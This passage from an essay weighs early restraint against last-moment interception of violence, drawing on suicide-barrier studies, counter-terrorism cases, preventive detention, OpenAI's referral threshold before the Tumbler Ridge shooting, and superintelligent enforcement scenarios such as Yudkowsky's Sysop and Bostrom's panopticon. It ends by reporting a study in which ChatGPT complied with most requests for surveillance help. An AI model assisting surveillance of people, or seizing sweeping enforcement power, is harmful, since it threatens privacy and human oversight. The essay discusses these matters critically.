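Rich would set the threshold slightly below the legal limit, because a driver who is barely legal is still somewhat dangerous and being refused a journey is much milder than a conviction. A much higher threshold, such as 0.15, would rarely stop anyone within the law and would still address most of the deaths in crashes involving drivers over the legal limit of 0.08. In 2010 there were nearly 10,000 such deaths, and more than 6,000 of them involved drivers above 0.15.

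NHTSA considers preventing a parked car from moving likely to be effective, but warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could be dangerous. In this case, intervening early is both safer and gentler, contrary to what the argument for waiting assumes.

Congress ordered the regulator in 2021 to require this technology in new cars, with a final rule due by November 2024. The regulator had neither issued nor formally proposed a rule by late October 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026). In February it told Congress that it knew of no product on sale that could detect alcohol accurately and without the driver's help. Supporters expected no decision before 2027, and carmakers would then have another two or three years to comply (Carrier Management, 2026). Some members of Congress want to abandon the plan. *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (Burlison, 2026), put forward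 in May, would have repealed the requirement.

Congress has overturned such a requirement before. In the 1970s the regulator briefly required devices that kept a car from starting until the driver fastened a seat belt. The public was furious, and Congress banned the regulator from requiring them.

### Threats and moral agents

The philosophers R. A. Duff and Sandra Marshall raised a different objection in *Benefits, Burdens and Responsibilities* (2000). They worried that situational measures treat people as threats to be managed rather than as moral agents who can understand why a crime is wrong. Criminal law at least treats an arsonist as someone who could choose better, whereas a fence only obstructs him.

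The usual reply is that a shopkeeper who locks up at night accuses no one in particular, so an honest passer-by has no reason to feel suspected. Clarke doesn't sharply divide criminals from everyone else, since anybody might offend in the wrong circumstances. People can also lock their doors and still teach children that stealing is wrong.

This reply works best for measures that really apply to everyone. Customers don't mind security tags on every coat, but a customer has good reason to feel insulted if a guard follows them around the shop. If the fence goes up because a superintelligence has named the arsonist, he could fairly take it as a judgement on him, even though it looks like any other fence.

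The objection also applies more strongly to some measures than to others. A notice that someone sleeps upstairs gives the arsonist a moral reason to stop and leaves the choice to him, whereas a match that can't light stops him without giving him a reason. An interceptor with time for both could warn him first and put out the match only if he ignored the warning.

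## Means restriction and what people do after being stopped

If something knocks the match from the arsonist's hand on Friday night, he still has his grudge and can come back on Saturday. The formula for choosing between detention and interception covers only one attempt. If people usually try again after being blocked, the interceptor has to succeed every time, and waiting to intercept looks riskier than it does under the formula.

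Means restriction makes a dangerous method of suicide or violence harder to reach or less deadly. It saves fewer lives if displacement is common, for example if many people switch to another method, which suicide researchers call substitution. The best evidence on what people do after being stopped comes from suicide prevention.

### A follow-up of 515 people

More than 2,000 people are known to have died by suicide at the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco since 1937. In 1978 Richard Seiden, a researcher at Berkeley, published a study of 515 people who had gone there to end their lives between 1937 and 1971 but had been persuaded not to. Branch reports in *Suicides were frequent at the Golden Gate Bridge. Not anymore* that 94 per cent of them were still alive or had died of natural causes. Seiden concluded that suicidal behaviour is "crisis-oriented and acute in nature".

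The other 6 per cent is about 31 people, some of whom may have died in accidents. If one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, as in the general population, a group of 515 would have fewer than two suicides in 30 years. So most of the people stopped at the bridge did not later kill themselves, but their risk probably stayed well above average.

Seiden could not compare the 515 people who were stopped with a randomly chosen group whom nobody stopped, because creating one would be unethical. The 515 may have been less determined than the people who died, since someone had been able to talk them out of it. Seiden may also have missed some later suicides, which would make the result look better than it was. People came to the bridge from other states and countries, so some could have died far away, and coroners could have recorded some suicides as accidents.

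The study also provides little evidence about people who are blocked without being persuaded, such as an arsonist whose match goes out. Somebody spoke to the people in the study, and they agreed, at least for the moment, to live.

Risk can also last much longer than a crisis. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* describes a 37-year follow-up of people who had survived self-poisoning, in which suicides were still occurring near the end. It cites a common estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of people who attempt suicide eventually die by it, with the highest risk in the first months and years. Most of the people Seiden followed, by contrast, had been stopped before they acted.

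### What the Golden Gate net changed

In January 2024 the bridge's operators completed a barrier along its full length, mostly a steel net below the walkways. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2025), in *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers*, compared deaths before, during and after installation. They also counted how often staff or others stepped in to help someone who seemed about to attempt suicide. The table adds the 2025 figures that Branch reports.

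| Period | Deaths a month | Interventions a month | Deaths as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation, 2000 to mid-2018 | 2.48 | 8.22 | 23% |
| During installation, mid-2018 to 2023 | 1.83 | 14.42 | 11% |
| 2024 | 0.67 | 11.00 | 6% |
| 2025 | 0.33 | 7.83 | 4% |

The Golden Gate Bridge had eight deaths in 2024 and four in 2025, compared with about 30 in a typical year before the net. None of the 2025 deaths came after May. Branch also reports one death early in 2026. That November, a man survived after surfers kept him afloat until a Coast Guard boat arrived (Maxwell, 2026, *Surfers Help Rescue Person From Water After Jump From Golden Gate Bridge*).

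Shin and colleagues estimate that the finished net was associated with a 73 per cent fall in deaths. The uncertainty range is wide, from 46 to 87 per cent, because there were only eight deaths in the first year, but the 2025 figure suggests the fall was real and lasting. A Swiss survey, *Comparing Different Suicide Prevention Measures at Bridges and Buildings*, found a similar reduction of 77 per cent at sites with safety nets. Shin and colleagues could not measure displacement, so they could not say how many lives the net saved overall.

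The net could reduce deaths by deterring people who see or have heard of it, or by catching those who jump. Staff can also reach people before they act. Anyone using the bridge as evidence for last-moment interception has to separate these effects, because only catching is clearly interception. Deterrence and a conversation with staff are both early prevention, even if the conversation happens a minute before the act.

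Nobody can count the people who stayed away because of the net. Shin and colleagues suggest that the prospect of injury may deter people, and the operators intended landing in the net to hurt. The number of people it has caught is not public either. The Golden Gate Bridge, Highway and Transportation District's *January 2024 Update On the Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Deterrent System* (2024) says that crews had rescued many people from the net but could not save everyone. The district's general manager later declined to tell Branch how many people had landed in it, for fear of encouraging others.

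Staff intervened 94 times in 2025, which the district says is about half as often as in a typical year before the net. That suggests deterrence, but the average for 2000 to mid-2018 was about 99 a year, so the apparent fall depends on which earlier years are used for comparison. The number of interventions also depends on how many staff are on duty and how alert they are. Still, deaths have fallen much more than interventions, so people in crisis are evidently still coming to the bridge, and far more of them are leaving alive.

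Staff probably deserve much of the credit for the fall in deaths. Annual deaths peaked in 2013, five years before installation began, while interventions rose every year until 2017.

A visible obstacle doesn't always work. *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide* examined incomplete barriers at four bridges. Deaths fell by 63 per cent at one and 74 per cent at another, but did not change significantly at the other two. A hidden interceptor that spoke to nobody could not offer conversation, and it could deter people only if they knew it was there.

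### Whether people go somewhere else

Thorton McKay, who survived a suicide attempt at the Golden Gate Bridge, thinks that people will find other ways to die and that the money should have gone to mental health care. In Rodríguez (2026), *Golden Gate Bridge deaths by suicide down 87%*, the psychologist Meredith Sears replies that there isn't much evidence that people switch when their preferred method is unavailable.

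Studies of other bridges mostly support Sears on nearby sites. After a fence went up on the Ellington Bridge in Washington, DC, in 1986, deaths there fell from 3.7 to 0.2 a year, while deaths at a neighbouring bridge rose only from 1.7 to 2.0, according to *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*. In Toronto, a study conducted 13 years after a barrier went up on the Bloor Street Viaduct found no increase at nearby bridges, Daily Hive reports in *Study shows the Bloor Street Viaduct's suicide prevention barriers work*.

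Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues (2023), in *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate*, examined whether a barrier on Melbourne's West Gate Bridge shifted suicides by jumping to other sites in the Australian state of Victoria. About 40 per cent of the state's suicides by jumping happened at the bridge before the barrier was installed, and none happened there afterwards. The statewide rate of such deaths was 65 per cent lower than expected without the barrier, and the rate at other bridges was also lower than expected.

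At places other than bridges, deaths rose from 93 in the 110 months before the work to 143 in the 105 months after it. After adjusting for population growth and a trend over time, the researchers found no evidence of a change at those places. If some of that trend was displacement, the adjustment would have hidden it.

The number of suicides in Victoria by all methods did not detectably change, but the bridge had accounted for only about ten of the state's nearly 600 suicides a year. Even if all of those people had lived, the total would have fallen by less than 2 per cent, too little for the study to detect. A psychiatrist who doubts the value of the Golden Gate net similarly notes in MDedge that many barrier studies found no effect on regional totals, but that jumping accounts for such a small share of suicides that an effect would be hard to see.

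### Gas and pesticides

Whether people switch to another method is easier to test when a country restricts one that accounts for a large share of its suicides. This happened by accident in Britain when suppliers made household gas much less poisonous. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that suicides by household gas fell markedly among men and women of all ages as the gas changed.

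Kreitman also found that suicides by other methods generally rose, sharply in some groups. Some of that rise may have come from people who would otherwise have used gas.

Sri Lanka banned several highly toxic pesticides in stages between 2008 and 2011. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* reports that the country's suicide rate fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per 100,000 people between 2011 and 2015. The rate of suicide by pesticide halved, from 8.5 to 4.2, while the rate for all other methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1. Even if that whole rise came from people switching methods, it offset only about a twentieth of the fall in pesticide deaths.

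*Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* attributes part of the large falls in suicide among young men and older women to the bans, and reports limited switching to other methods. But it says restricting methods may not be enough for young women.

The Sri Lankan evidence is closer to interception than the evidence from bridges, because many people still made an attempt, but the pesticide bans made it less likely to kill them. *Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka* examined hospital admissions from 2004 to 2019 and found that the proportion of people admitted for pesticide poisoning who died fell, and was lowest after the bans. Deaths from other kinds of poisoning did not rise to make up the difference.

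South Korea shows how hard it can be to tell whether people switch methods when one is restricted. Pesticides' share of suicides fell from 21.8 to 7.2 per cent after a ban, but deaths by another method rose about sevenfold. *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality* gives two reasons to doubt that people switched from one to the other. The other method had begun to spread in 2008, before the ban, and only 7 per cent of those who died by it were 65 or older, compared with 55 per cent of those who died by pesticide.

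Together, these national figures make it unlikely that most people who lose access to one method switch to another. Some probably do, however, so Sears's reassurance seems a little too strong.

### How long a suicidal crisis lasts

The usual explanation is that a crisis often passes before the person finds another way to act on it. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* adds that even people who switch methods are more likely to survive if the most lethal ones are out of reach. It also repeats the stronger claim that a crisis will not recur once help has prevented a death, but the 37-year follow-up shows that this is not true of everyone.

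Several researchers have asked survivors of suicide attempts how quickly they acted. Simon and colleagues (2001) interviewed 153 people in Houston, aged 13 to 34, who had survived nearly fatal attempts. About a quarter said they made the attempt less than five minutes after deciding to. Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) asked 82 patients how long before the attempt that episode of suicidal thinking had begun, and almost half said ten minutes or less.

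These answers depend on what people remember after a crisis and what they count as deciding. Anestis and colleagues (2014) pooled earlier studies and found only a weak link between impulsive personality and suicidal behaviour. They doubt that people often attempt suicide without planning. Both findings can be true, because someone may think about suicide for years, settle on a method months ahead and still make the final decision in a few minutes. A barrier could help that person too, if the readiness to act fades sooner than the wish to die.

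Some survivors describe regretting their decision at once. Kevin Hines, who survived an attempt at the Golden Gate Bridge, told East Idaho News in *'All I wanted to do was live'* that he immediately wanted to live, and that thousands of other survivors had told him they felt the same. People who regret an attempt may be more likely to seek him out, so the accounts he hears don't show how common such regret is.

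Short crises are a reason to have someone or something ready to step in at the last minute, especially when a person decides too late for anyone to foresee it. But they don't show that waiting is better than acting earlier. Keeping the person away from danger until the crisis passes could also work, as could a conversation on Wednesday. A night in a cell might give the arsonist's anger as much time to fade as a failed attempt would.

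### From suicide to attacks on others

Of the different kinds of violence, violence in a sudden quarrel is probably the most like a suicidal crisis. A furious man may be grateful the next morning that someone took a bottle out of his hand. A planned killing is different, because the motive may have lasted for months and the attacker may regret only that he failed. Someone who attacks for a political or religious cause may also have comrades who will try in his place.

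People sometimes go on to attack after police have stopped them. In October 1980 police at Nashville airport confiscated three handguns from John Hinckley, who had been following President Jimmy Carter. Hinckley bought more guns and shot Carter's successor, Ronald Reagan, the following March. In September 1975 police in San Francisco took a revolver from Sara Jane Moore, who bought another the next day and fired it at President Gerald Ford. In both cases, early prevention removed a weapon but left the intention in place.

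These cases are famous because of what happened next. People who give up after the police take their weapons rarely become famous, so we can't tell from such cases how often a blocked attacker tries again. The 94 per cent success rate from Seiden's study would be a poor estimate for the arsonist, who wants to hurt someone else and has nobody helping him change his mind.

The risk from repeated attempts is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let q be the chance that the interceptor fails to stop an attempt, and r the chance that the man tries again after each attempt it stops. If neither changes, the chance that he eventually succeeds, once he has begun his first attempt, is

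q / (1 − r × (1 − q)).

With the reliable interceptor from the arson example, q is 0.05. The table shows how much depends on r.

| Chance of trying again after each block | Chance that he eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.06 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.9 | 34% |
| 1 | 100% |

At r = 0.9, an interceptor that fails once in a thousand attempts would give him about a 1 per cent chance of eventually succeeding, ten times his chance on a single attempt. That chance could be higher if he learns from each failure, or lower if fear of being stopped again discourages him.

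Detention until Saturday doesn't remove this risk either, because he can go to the workshop the following week. A fair comparison has to include what he is likely to do both after his release and after a failed attempt. Early restraint could raise r if two humiliating days in a cell make him angrier. If an invisible device puts out his match and he assumes it was damp, he may strike another. A mediator who settles the quarrel over the money could lower r whether she comes on Tuesday or the morning after the attempt.

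## What police and courts show about acting late and acting early

The odds in the arsonist example are invented, but police officers and judges make the same choice about real people. They can watch a suspect until he acts, restrain him beforehand or try to help him, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### A bomb that could not explode

In November 2010 Mohamed Mohamud, a student, parked a van beside a crowd at a Christmas tree lighting in Portland, Oregon. The van held an inert bomb that an FBI agent had built, and the two men helping him were undercover agents posing as al-Qaeda members. Mohamud left by car and dialled the number he thought would detonate the bomb. When nothing happened, he dialled again, and FBI agents arrested him.

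This sting came close to last-moment interception. Mohamud made the final decision to attack and took the final step, but his bomb put nobody in the square in danger. Waiting also produced strong evidence. At Mohamud's trial, nobody disputed that he had tried to bomb the square, whereas the New York judges reversed Rizzo's conviction because he had found nobody to rob. The agents had also given Mohamud chances to turn back, telling him there was "no shame" in dropping the plan and reminding him more than once that he had a choice.

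Mohamud's defence was entrapment, that the government had induced him to commit a crime he was not already inclined to commit. The appeal judge John Owens (2016), in *United States v. Mohamud*, thought the defence had made a solid case. After months of surveillance, the FBI's own case agent believed that Mohamud had left his radical ideas behind and was easily manipulated. In the summer of 2010, the authorities stopped him from boarding a flight to Alaska, where he planned to work with his roommate. Soon afterwards an undercover agent emailed him. Over the next five months, agents praised his writing, gave him $2,800 to buy components and rent an apartment, and staged a test explosion in the countryside.

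Prosecutors can defeat an entrapment defence by proving that the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime before agents contacted him, or that the agents did not induce it. The jury convicted Mohamud, and the appeal judges upheld the verdict, giving most weight to his lack of reluctance. At their first meeting, an agent listed five ways to be a good Muslim, from daily prayer to martyrdom. Mohamud almost immediately chose to "become operational", saying he meant a car bomb. He later picked the target himself. Before the FBI contacted him, he had written for an online magazine aimed at al-Qaeda supporters. The trial judge still considered the case "imperfect" entrapment, and sentenced him to 30 years instead of the 40 prosecutors wanted.

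The sting proved what Mohamud would do once undercover FBI agents had given him money, encouragement and a fake bomb. A forecast of harm is about what he would have done if the FBI had left him alone, which the sting could not prove. The agents supplied the bomb because they could not safely wait to see whether he would get a real one. An interceptor able to disable any bomb at the last second could have waited without offering him one, which would have avoided any accusation of entrapment and might have shown that he would never build a bomb.

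### When to arrest the aircraft plotters

Detectives who can't control the bomb have to decide how long to let a plot run. Peter Clarke, then head of counter-terrorism at London's Metropolitan Police, said in a lecture that catching a terrorist with the bomb in his hands might give the strongest evidence, but was too risky when attackers gave no warning and were willing to die (Clarke, 2007, *Learning from experience*). He said his officers now stepped in when the danger to the public became unacceptable, whether or not they had enough evidence for a trial.

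Two cases from 2004 show the difference between acting late and acting early. In Operation Crevice, the police let a plot to build fertiliser bombs continue while they gathered evidence through surveillance on an unprecedented scale. They also secretly swapped the fertiliser for a harmless substance, which made waiting much safer. Five men later received life sentences. In the other case, the police could not tell from surveillance how close Dhiren Barot was to an attack, so they arrested him at once. Peter Clarke says they had no admissible evidence when they arrested him and found enough to charge him only at the very end of the permitted detention period. Barot eventually pleaded guilty to conspiracy to murder.

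Early action can also go badly wrong. In June 2006 police raided a house in Forest Gate, east London, after receiving intelligence about a chemical bomb. They shot a man in the shoulder and found no bomb. The police complaints commission concluded that, given the intelligence, the operation had been necessary and proportionate.

Two months later the police arrested a group that planned to blow up airliners over the Atlantic with liquid explosives in drinks bottles. British officers had wanted to keep watching, but Pakistan had just arrested Rashid Rauf, the plotters' contact there, after pressure from American officials. The British feared that the news would make the others hide or attack immediately. According to an unnamed police official in CBS News' *U.K.: U.S. Undercut Terror Arrests*, the arrests came two days before a planned rehearsal, in which one suspect would have tried to take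 a bottle of explosive through airport security.

At the first trial, in 2008, the jury convicted three men of conspiring to murder, but did not agree that they had meant to bomb aircraft. It reached no verdict on four others and acquitted one. British officials blamed the early arrests for the outcome, and said up to five more would-be bombers might have escaped. Michael Chertoff, the US homeland security secretary, denied that the two governments had disagreed about the timing, and said he had seen cases in which people died because investigators waited too long.

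The retrial in 2009 weakens the complaint about timing. The jury convicted the same three men of the aircraft plot after prosecutors introduced coded emails the men had exchanged with their handler before the arrests. Los Angeles Times' *Three Britons convicted of plot to blow up planes* explains that prosecutors could not use the emails at the first trial because British courts do not admit intercepted messages. Investigators later got the originals from internet providers in the United States. For these three men, the rules of evidence seem to have mattered at least as much as the date of arrest. In 2010, a third jury found three more members of the group guilty of conspiracy to murder.

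The dispute was over a few days, and nobody in it proposed waiting for the last moment. Arresting the men after letting the rehearsal go ahead would still have been early restraint. Rauf's arrest shows how an outsider can suddenly bring forward the last safe moment to act.

### People confined because they seemed dangerous

When officials restrain someone, they usually can't find out whether he would have hurt anybody. The best evidence comes from cases where they have to let people go. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of Johnnie Baxstrom, whom New York had kept in a secure hospital for mentally ill prisoners after his sentence ended. The state had denied him the hearing it gave other patients before committing them. Doctors had considered 967 people in a similar position too dangerous for ordinary psychiatric hospitals, but after the ruling the state had to move them there.

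The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza found that about 20 per cent of these patients assaulted somebody over four years, in hospital or after release. Staff thought only 26 of the 967 too dangerous to keep and sent them back to a secure hospital. So even if secure confinement would have prevented every assault, New York had been confining about five people for each one who became violent, and 37 for each one sent back. However, the patients' average age was about 47, and many remained in hospital, where staff could intervene. A group of young men living at home might have been more violent.

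From 2005, judges in England and Wales could impose imprisonment for public protection on convicted offenders whom they considered likely to cause serious harm. Prisoners served a minimum term as punishment, then stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that they were safe to release. Ministers expected about 900 extra prisoners, but courts imposed more than 8,000 of these sentences before Parliament abolished them in 2012.

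People already serving these sentences were not automatically released when the sentences were abolished. In mid-2025 about 2,500 were in prison. Roughly 1,000 had never been released, and the rest had been released and later recalled. Some had struggled to get places on the courses they needed to take to show that they had changed, and in 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that holding three such men without access to courses had been arbitrary. There is no reliable count of the attacks these sentences prevented, because no comparable group went free. A prisoner who has not attacked anyone may be harmless or may just have lacked the opportunity.

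Gun removal orders are a much milder form of early restraint. In more than 20 American states, police officers can ask a judge to temporarily take guns away from someone who appears dangerous, and in many of these states relatives can ask too. An order issued after a full hearing typically lasts up to a year. Unlike the police who confiscated guns from Hinckley and Moore, the judge also forbids the person to buy replacements.

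Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues estimated in 2024, from gun-removal orders in four states, that about 17 orders prevent one suicide, or about 13 when the person was known to be at risk of suicide. Earlier estimates from Connecticut and Indiana ranged from 10 to 20. The researchers counted the suicides that still happened, used the methods involved to estimate how many attempts there had been, and then calculated how many more people would have died with guns available. This was not a randomised trial, and the result depends on their assumptions about who would have used a gun.

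Keeping guns from 17 people for up to a year to save one life seems reasonable, if the estimate is close. Few people would accept 17 indefinite prison sentences for the same benefit. But the estimate covers only suicides, and nobody has a comparably good one for murders. Murders are rarer among people subject to these orders, and it is harder to tell whether removing a gun prevented one.

### Jobs and therapy for men at risk

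READI Chicago offered men likely to be involved in violence an 18-month subsidised job and cognitive behavioural therapy, in which they practised noticing dangerous patterns of thought and responding differently. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 2,456 men either to be offered a place or to a control group that could use other services.

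An algorithm picked some of the men from police records of arrests and victims, outreach workers recommended others, and the rest were leaving prison or jail. All three groups were in great danger. More than a third of the men had already been shot. Over the next 20 months, men in the control group were shot or killed at a rate of 11 per 100, which was 52 times the city's average.

READI did not detectably change the study's main outcome, an index chosen in advance that combined being shot or killed, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65 per cent among participants, but this could be due to chance once the researchers adjusted for testing three outcomes. Participants were shot or killed 12 per cent less often and faced 11 per cent more arrests for other serious violence, but neither difference was statistically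 significant.

READI did much better with men referred by outreach workers. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 per cent, and they were shot or killed 43 per cent less often. Before seeing the results, the researchers had planned to compare the referral routes, which makes this finding more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards. UChicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023) still calls for replication, partly because the pandemic interrupted the programme and shrank the study.

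The outreach workers also knew things that were not in the police records. Among men with the same predicted risk, those the workers referred were usually more likely to be involved in shootings than those the algorithm chose. But violence fell only among the referred men whom the algorithm also rated as high risk. Bhatt and colleagues found that people and software together were best at predicting whom a programme will help, which is a different task from predicting who will be violent.

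READI combined jobs with therapy, so the trial can't show which mattered more. In *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?*, Grewal, Kang and colleagues (2025) suspect that the therapy was essential, because jobs alone did not reduce violence in earlier research. A trial in Liberia supports this view, although its participants were mostly street criminals rather than men likely to be shot. Therapy combined with a $200 cash grant reduced crime and violence for at least ten years, while cash alone had no lasting effect.

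Becoming a Man, which offers therapy but no job, brings teenage boys in Chicago schools together in groups to practise slowing down before they react. In one exercise, a boy has 30 seconds to get a ball out of his partner's fist. Most boys try force, and the group leader then asks why nobody simply asked for the ball. In two randomised trials that Sara Heller and colleagues published in 2017, arrests for violent crime fell by 45 to 50 per cent during the programme. In the first trial, the fall did not clearly continue after the programme ended.

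The table shows how many people each of these measures affects for every harm averted. The READI figures are calculated from the changes among participants.

| Measure | What it does to each person | People affected per harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| New York's secure hospitals | Confines them for years | At least 5 per person who became violent |
| Imprisonment for public protection | Confines them with no fixed end | Unknown |
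| Gun removal orders | Removes their guns, usually for up to a year | About 17 per suicide |
| READI, all participants | Offers a job and therapy | About 45 per shooting or homicide arrest, if the fall was real |
| READI, outreach referrals | Offers a job and therapy | About 30 per such arrest, and 18 per shooting or killing of a participant |

The table can't rank the measures because the harms in its last column differ. Arrests are also a poor measure of shootings, because Chicago police make no arrest in most of them. But READI achieved its results without restraining anyone, and men who would never have shot anybody still got a job.

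But only 55 per cent of the men offered a place attended even one day. The men in the study were at extraordinary risk, but without READI they would have made up only about 6 per cent of the city's shooting and homicide victims. An interceptor that relied on offers of help would still need a way to stop people who refused them or whom nobody had identified.

### OpenAI's threshold before Tumbler Ridge

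Someone who learns of a possible attack can also tell the police. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to Canadian police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had banned her account the previous June without alerting the police.

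An automated system had flagged the account, and human reviewers had examined it. OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that it had considered a referral but its rules required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In a letter to Canada's AI minister later that month, OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), said that reviewers had not seen credible and imminent planning.

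The letter also described a looser rule, under which reviewers now allow for the possibility that someone planning violence may never mention the target, method or timing to a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under this rule. The loosening apparently began before the shooting, since the letter dates work on the criteria to "several months ago". OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The attacker had used a second account, which the company found only after her name became public.

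OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, keeps the requirement of an "imminent and credible" risk but says the company applies it flexibly. In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). That month the province's attorney general said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*). In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). No one has proven that a referral to the police in June would have prevented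 the attack in February.

Imminence was a poor test for a company in OpenAI's position. Requiring it makes most sense when someone is about to use force and could safely wait. Telling the police is not a use of force, although it may lead to one. OpenAI also had no way to stop a shooting on the day. Once it banned the account, it could no longer see what she wrote there, so its last chance to help may have come months before the attack, when nothing was imminent.

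The drawback of a lower threshold is that more harmless people are referred to the police. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of those users will go on to attack somebody. If the company refers them all, it refers 999 harmless people for each attacker. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do next. A conversation at the front door is a modest burden, but the police could shoot an innocent person in a raid like the one in Forest Gate.

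### What a superintelligence could do better

Many of these problems arise because people lack information or can't act fast enough. Officers arrested Barot early because they couldn't tell how far his plans had gone. The doctors in New York confined harmless patients because they couldn't tell which ones were dangerous. A superintelligence could reassess a prisoner every day instead of leaving him to wait years for a course. If it could stop an attack within a second, an unexpected arrest in Pakistan need not force it to act. It would also have less need to gather evidence for a trial first.

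Other problems would remain. A man jailed for two days loses that time no matter who jailed him, and some people would still refuse help.

Even a more intelligent forecaster would have difficulty checking its forecasts about people who are already under restraint. New York learned how often its doctors were wrong only because a court made it move their patients. A superintelligence that detained everyone it expected to attack would have no direct way to find out whether five or 50 in every 100 would have turned back. It could count them if it waited until the last moment to intervene.

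## The surveillance and power that waiting requires

A superintelligence that waits to see which would-be arsonists turn back at the last moment has to be watching when each one reaches the door, so that it can stop those who don't. The argument for waiting assumes that the superintelligence can stop the act later as surely as it can now. For this to hold for every would-be arsonist, it must know what everyone is doing, have some means of intervening close enough to act anywhere in time, and almost never fail.

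### Watching every door

The longer an interceptor waits, the more equipment it needs nearby. Suppose it fights fires with drones that fly at 50 metres per second. With six seconds' warning, each drone can protect everything within 300 metres, so a city of 1,000 square kilometres needs at least 3,500 of them. With one second's warning, each can protect only what is within 50 metres, and the city needs at least 127,000.

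The number of people a last-moment interceptor must watch depends on how much it relies on forecasts of what people will do. If it follows only the people it expects to attack, it will miss attackers it failed to predict. If it doesn't use these forecasts, like a filter that stops a car short of a wall, it has to watch everybody. The less it constrains people in advance, the more closely it must watch them. Guards who detain a predicted arsonist in advance need to watch one cell, while an interceptor that lets everyone move freely until someone strikes a match needs to watch every doorway. A fence is an exception because it constrains people very little and works without surveillance.

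Early restraint can invade privacy more deeply, though. A forecaster needs to know about a man's debts, messages and moods to predict on Monday that his grudge will lead him to start a fire on Friday, while an interceptor only has to detect petrol and a flame on the day. An interceptor made of devices like sprinklers, which react to heat without recording who lit the fire, could leave people a good deal of privacy, but nobody could check whether it had acted rightly. If it kept records, it would hold a history of everyone's movements that a blackmailer or a secret police force would want.

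### An operating system for the solar system

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes something close to pure last-moment interception. Its Sysop (system operator) is a superintelligence that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. The glossary calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagines a man who hates any appearance of interference. He can do anything he likes with the matter he controls until he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, at which point he gets an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy, but uses it to show that an all-powerful system need not meddle.

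The case for a Sysop, a single system underlying all communities, responds to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in independent communities called polises. Yudkowsky sees two dangers in that arrangement that a Sysop would prevent. If each new superintelligence founds its own polis, most may be good, but sooner or later one will attack and absorb everyone whose defences are too weak. Yudkowsky compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If defences are impregnable instead, a ruler could create and torture trillions of people inside a polis, and no one outside could rescue them.

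Yudkowsky presents the Sysop as a prediction about what a benevolent superintelligence would probably choose, and says that such scenarios "are not moral primitives". If someone showed that neither danger was real, or that a Sysop wouldn't help, there would be no reason to have one. Yudkowsky also treats the objection that no single entity can be trusted with power as a factual claim. If it is true, a benevolent superintelligence would leave people in several independent civilisations.

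Yudkowsky has since disowned most of his writing from 2001 and earlier. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he preferred a small set of universal background rules that people could learn and understand, and warned against an AI that sacrificed people's liberty to keep them from harm.

The Sysop can wait until the last moment to block the laser, but probably not to stop a rival superintelligence. If a hostile superintelligence could overwhelm everyone who lacks strong defences, the Sysop may have to prevent people from building one at all. The freedom to do anything with your own matter until the last second would then depend on an early restriction on everybody.

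### A camera around every neck

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Bostrom (2019) starts from a different danger. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only a few people wanted to, they would destroy one city after another. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nobody can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

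Bostrom describes a possible remedy called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones, which has the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer at a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police rapid response unit or a drone. Police arrest only the few who carry on after repeated warnings.

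Bostrom calculates that if the tags cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its economic output. For 8 billion people that is about $1.1 trillion a year, though savings on police, courts and prisons might cover it. Surveillance expertise is also becoming easier to get. In tests described in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), the chatbot complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance.

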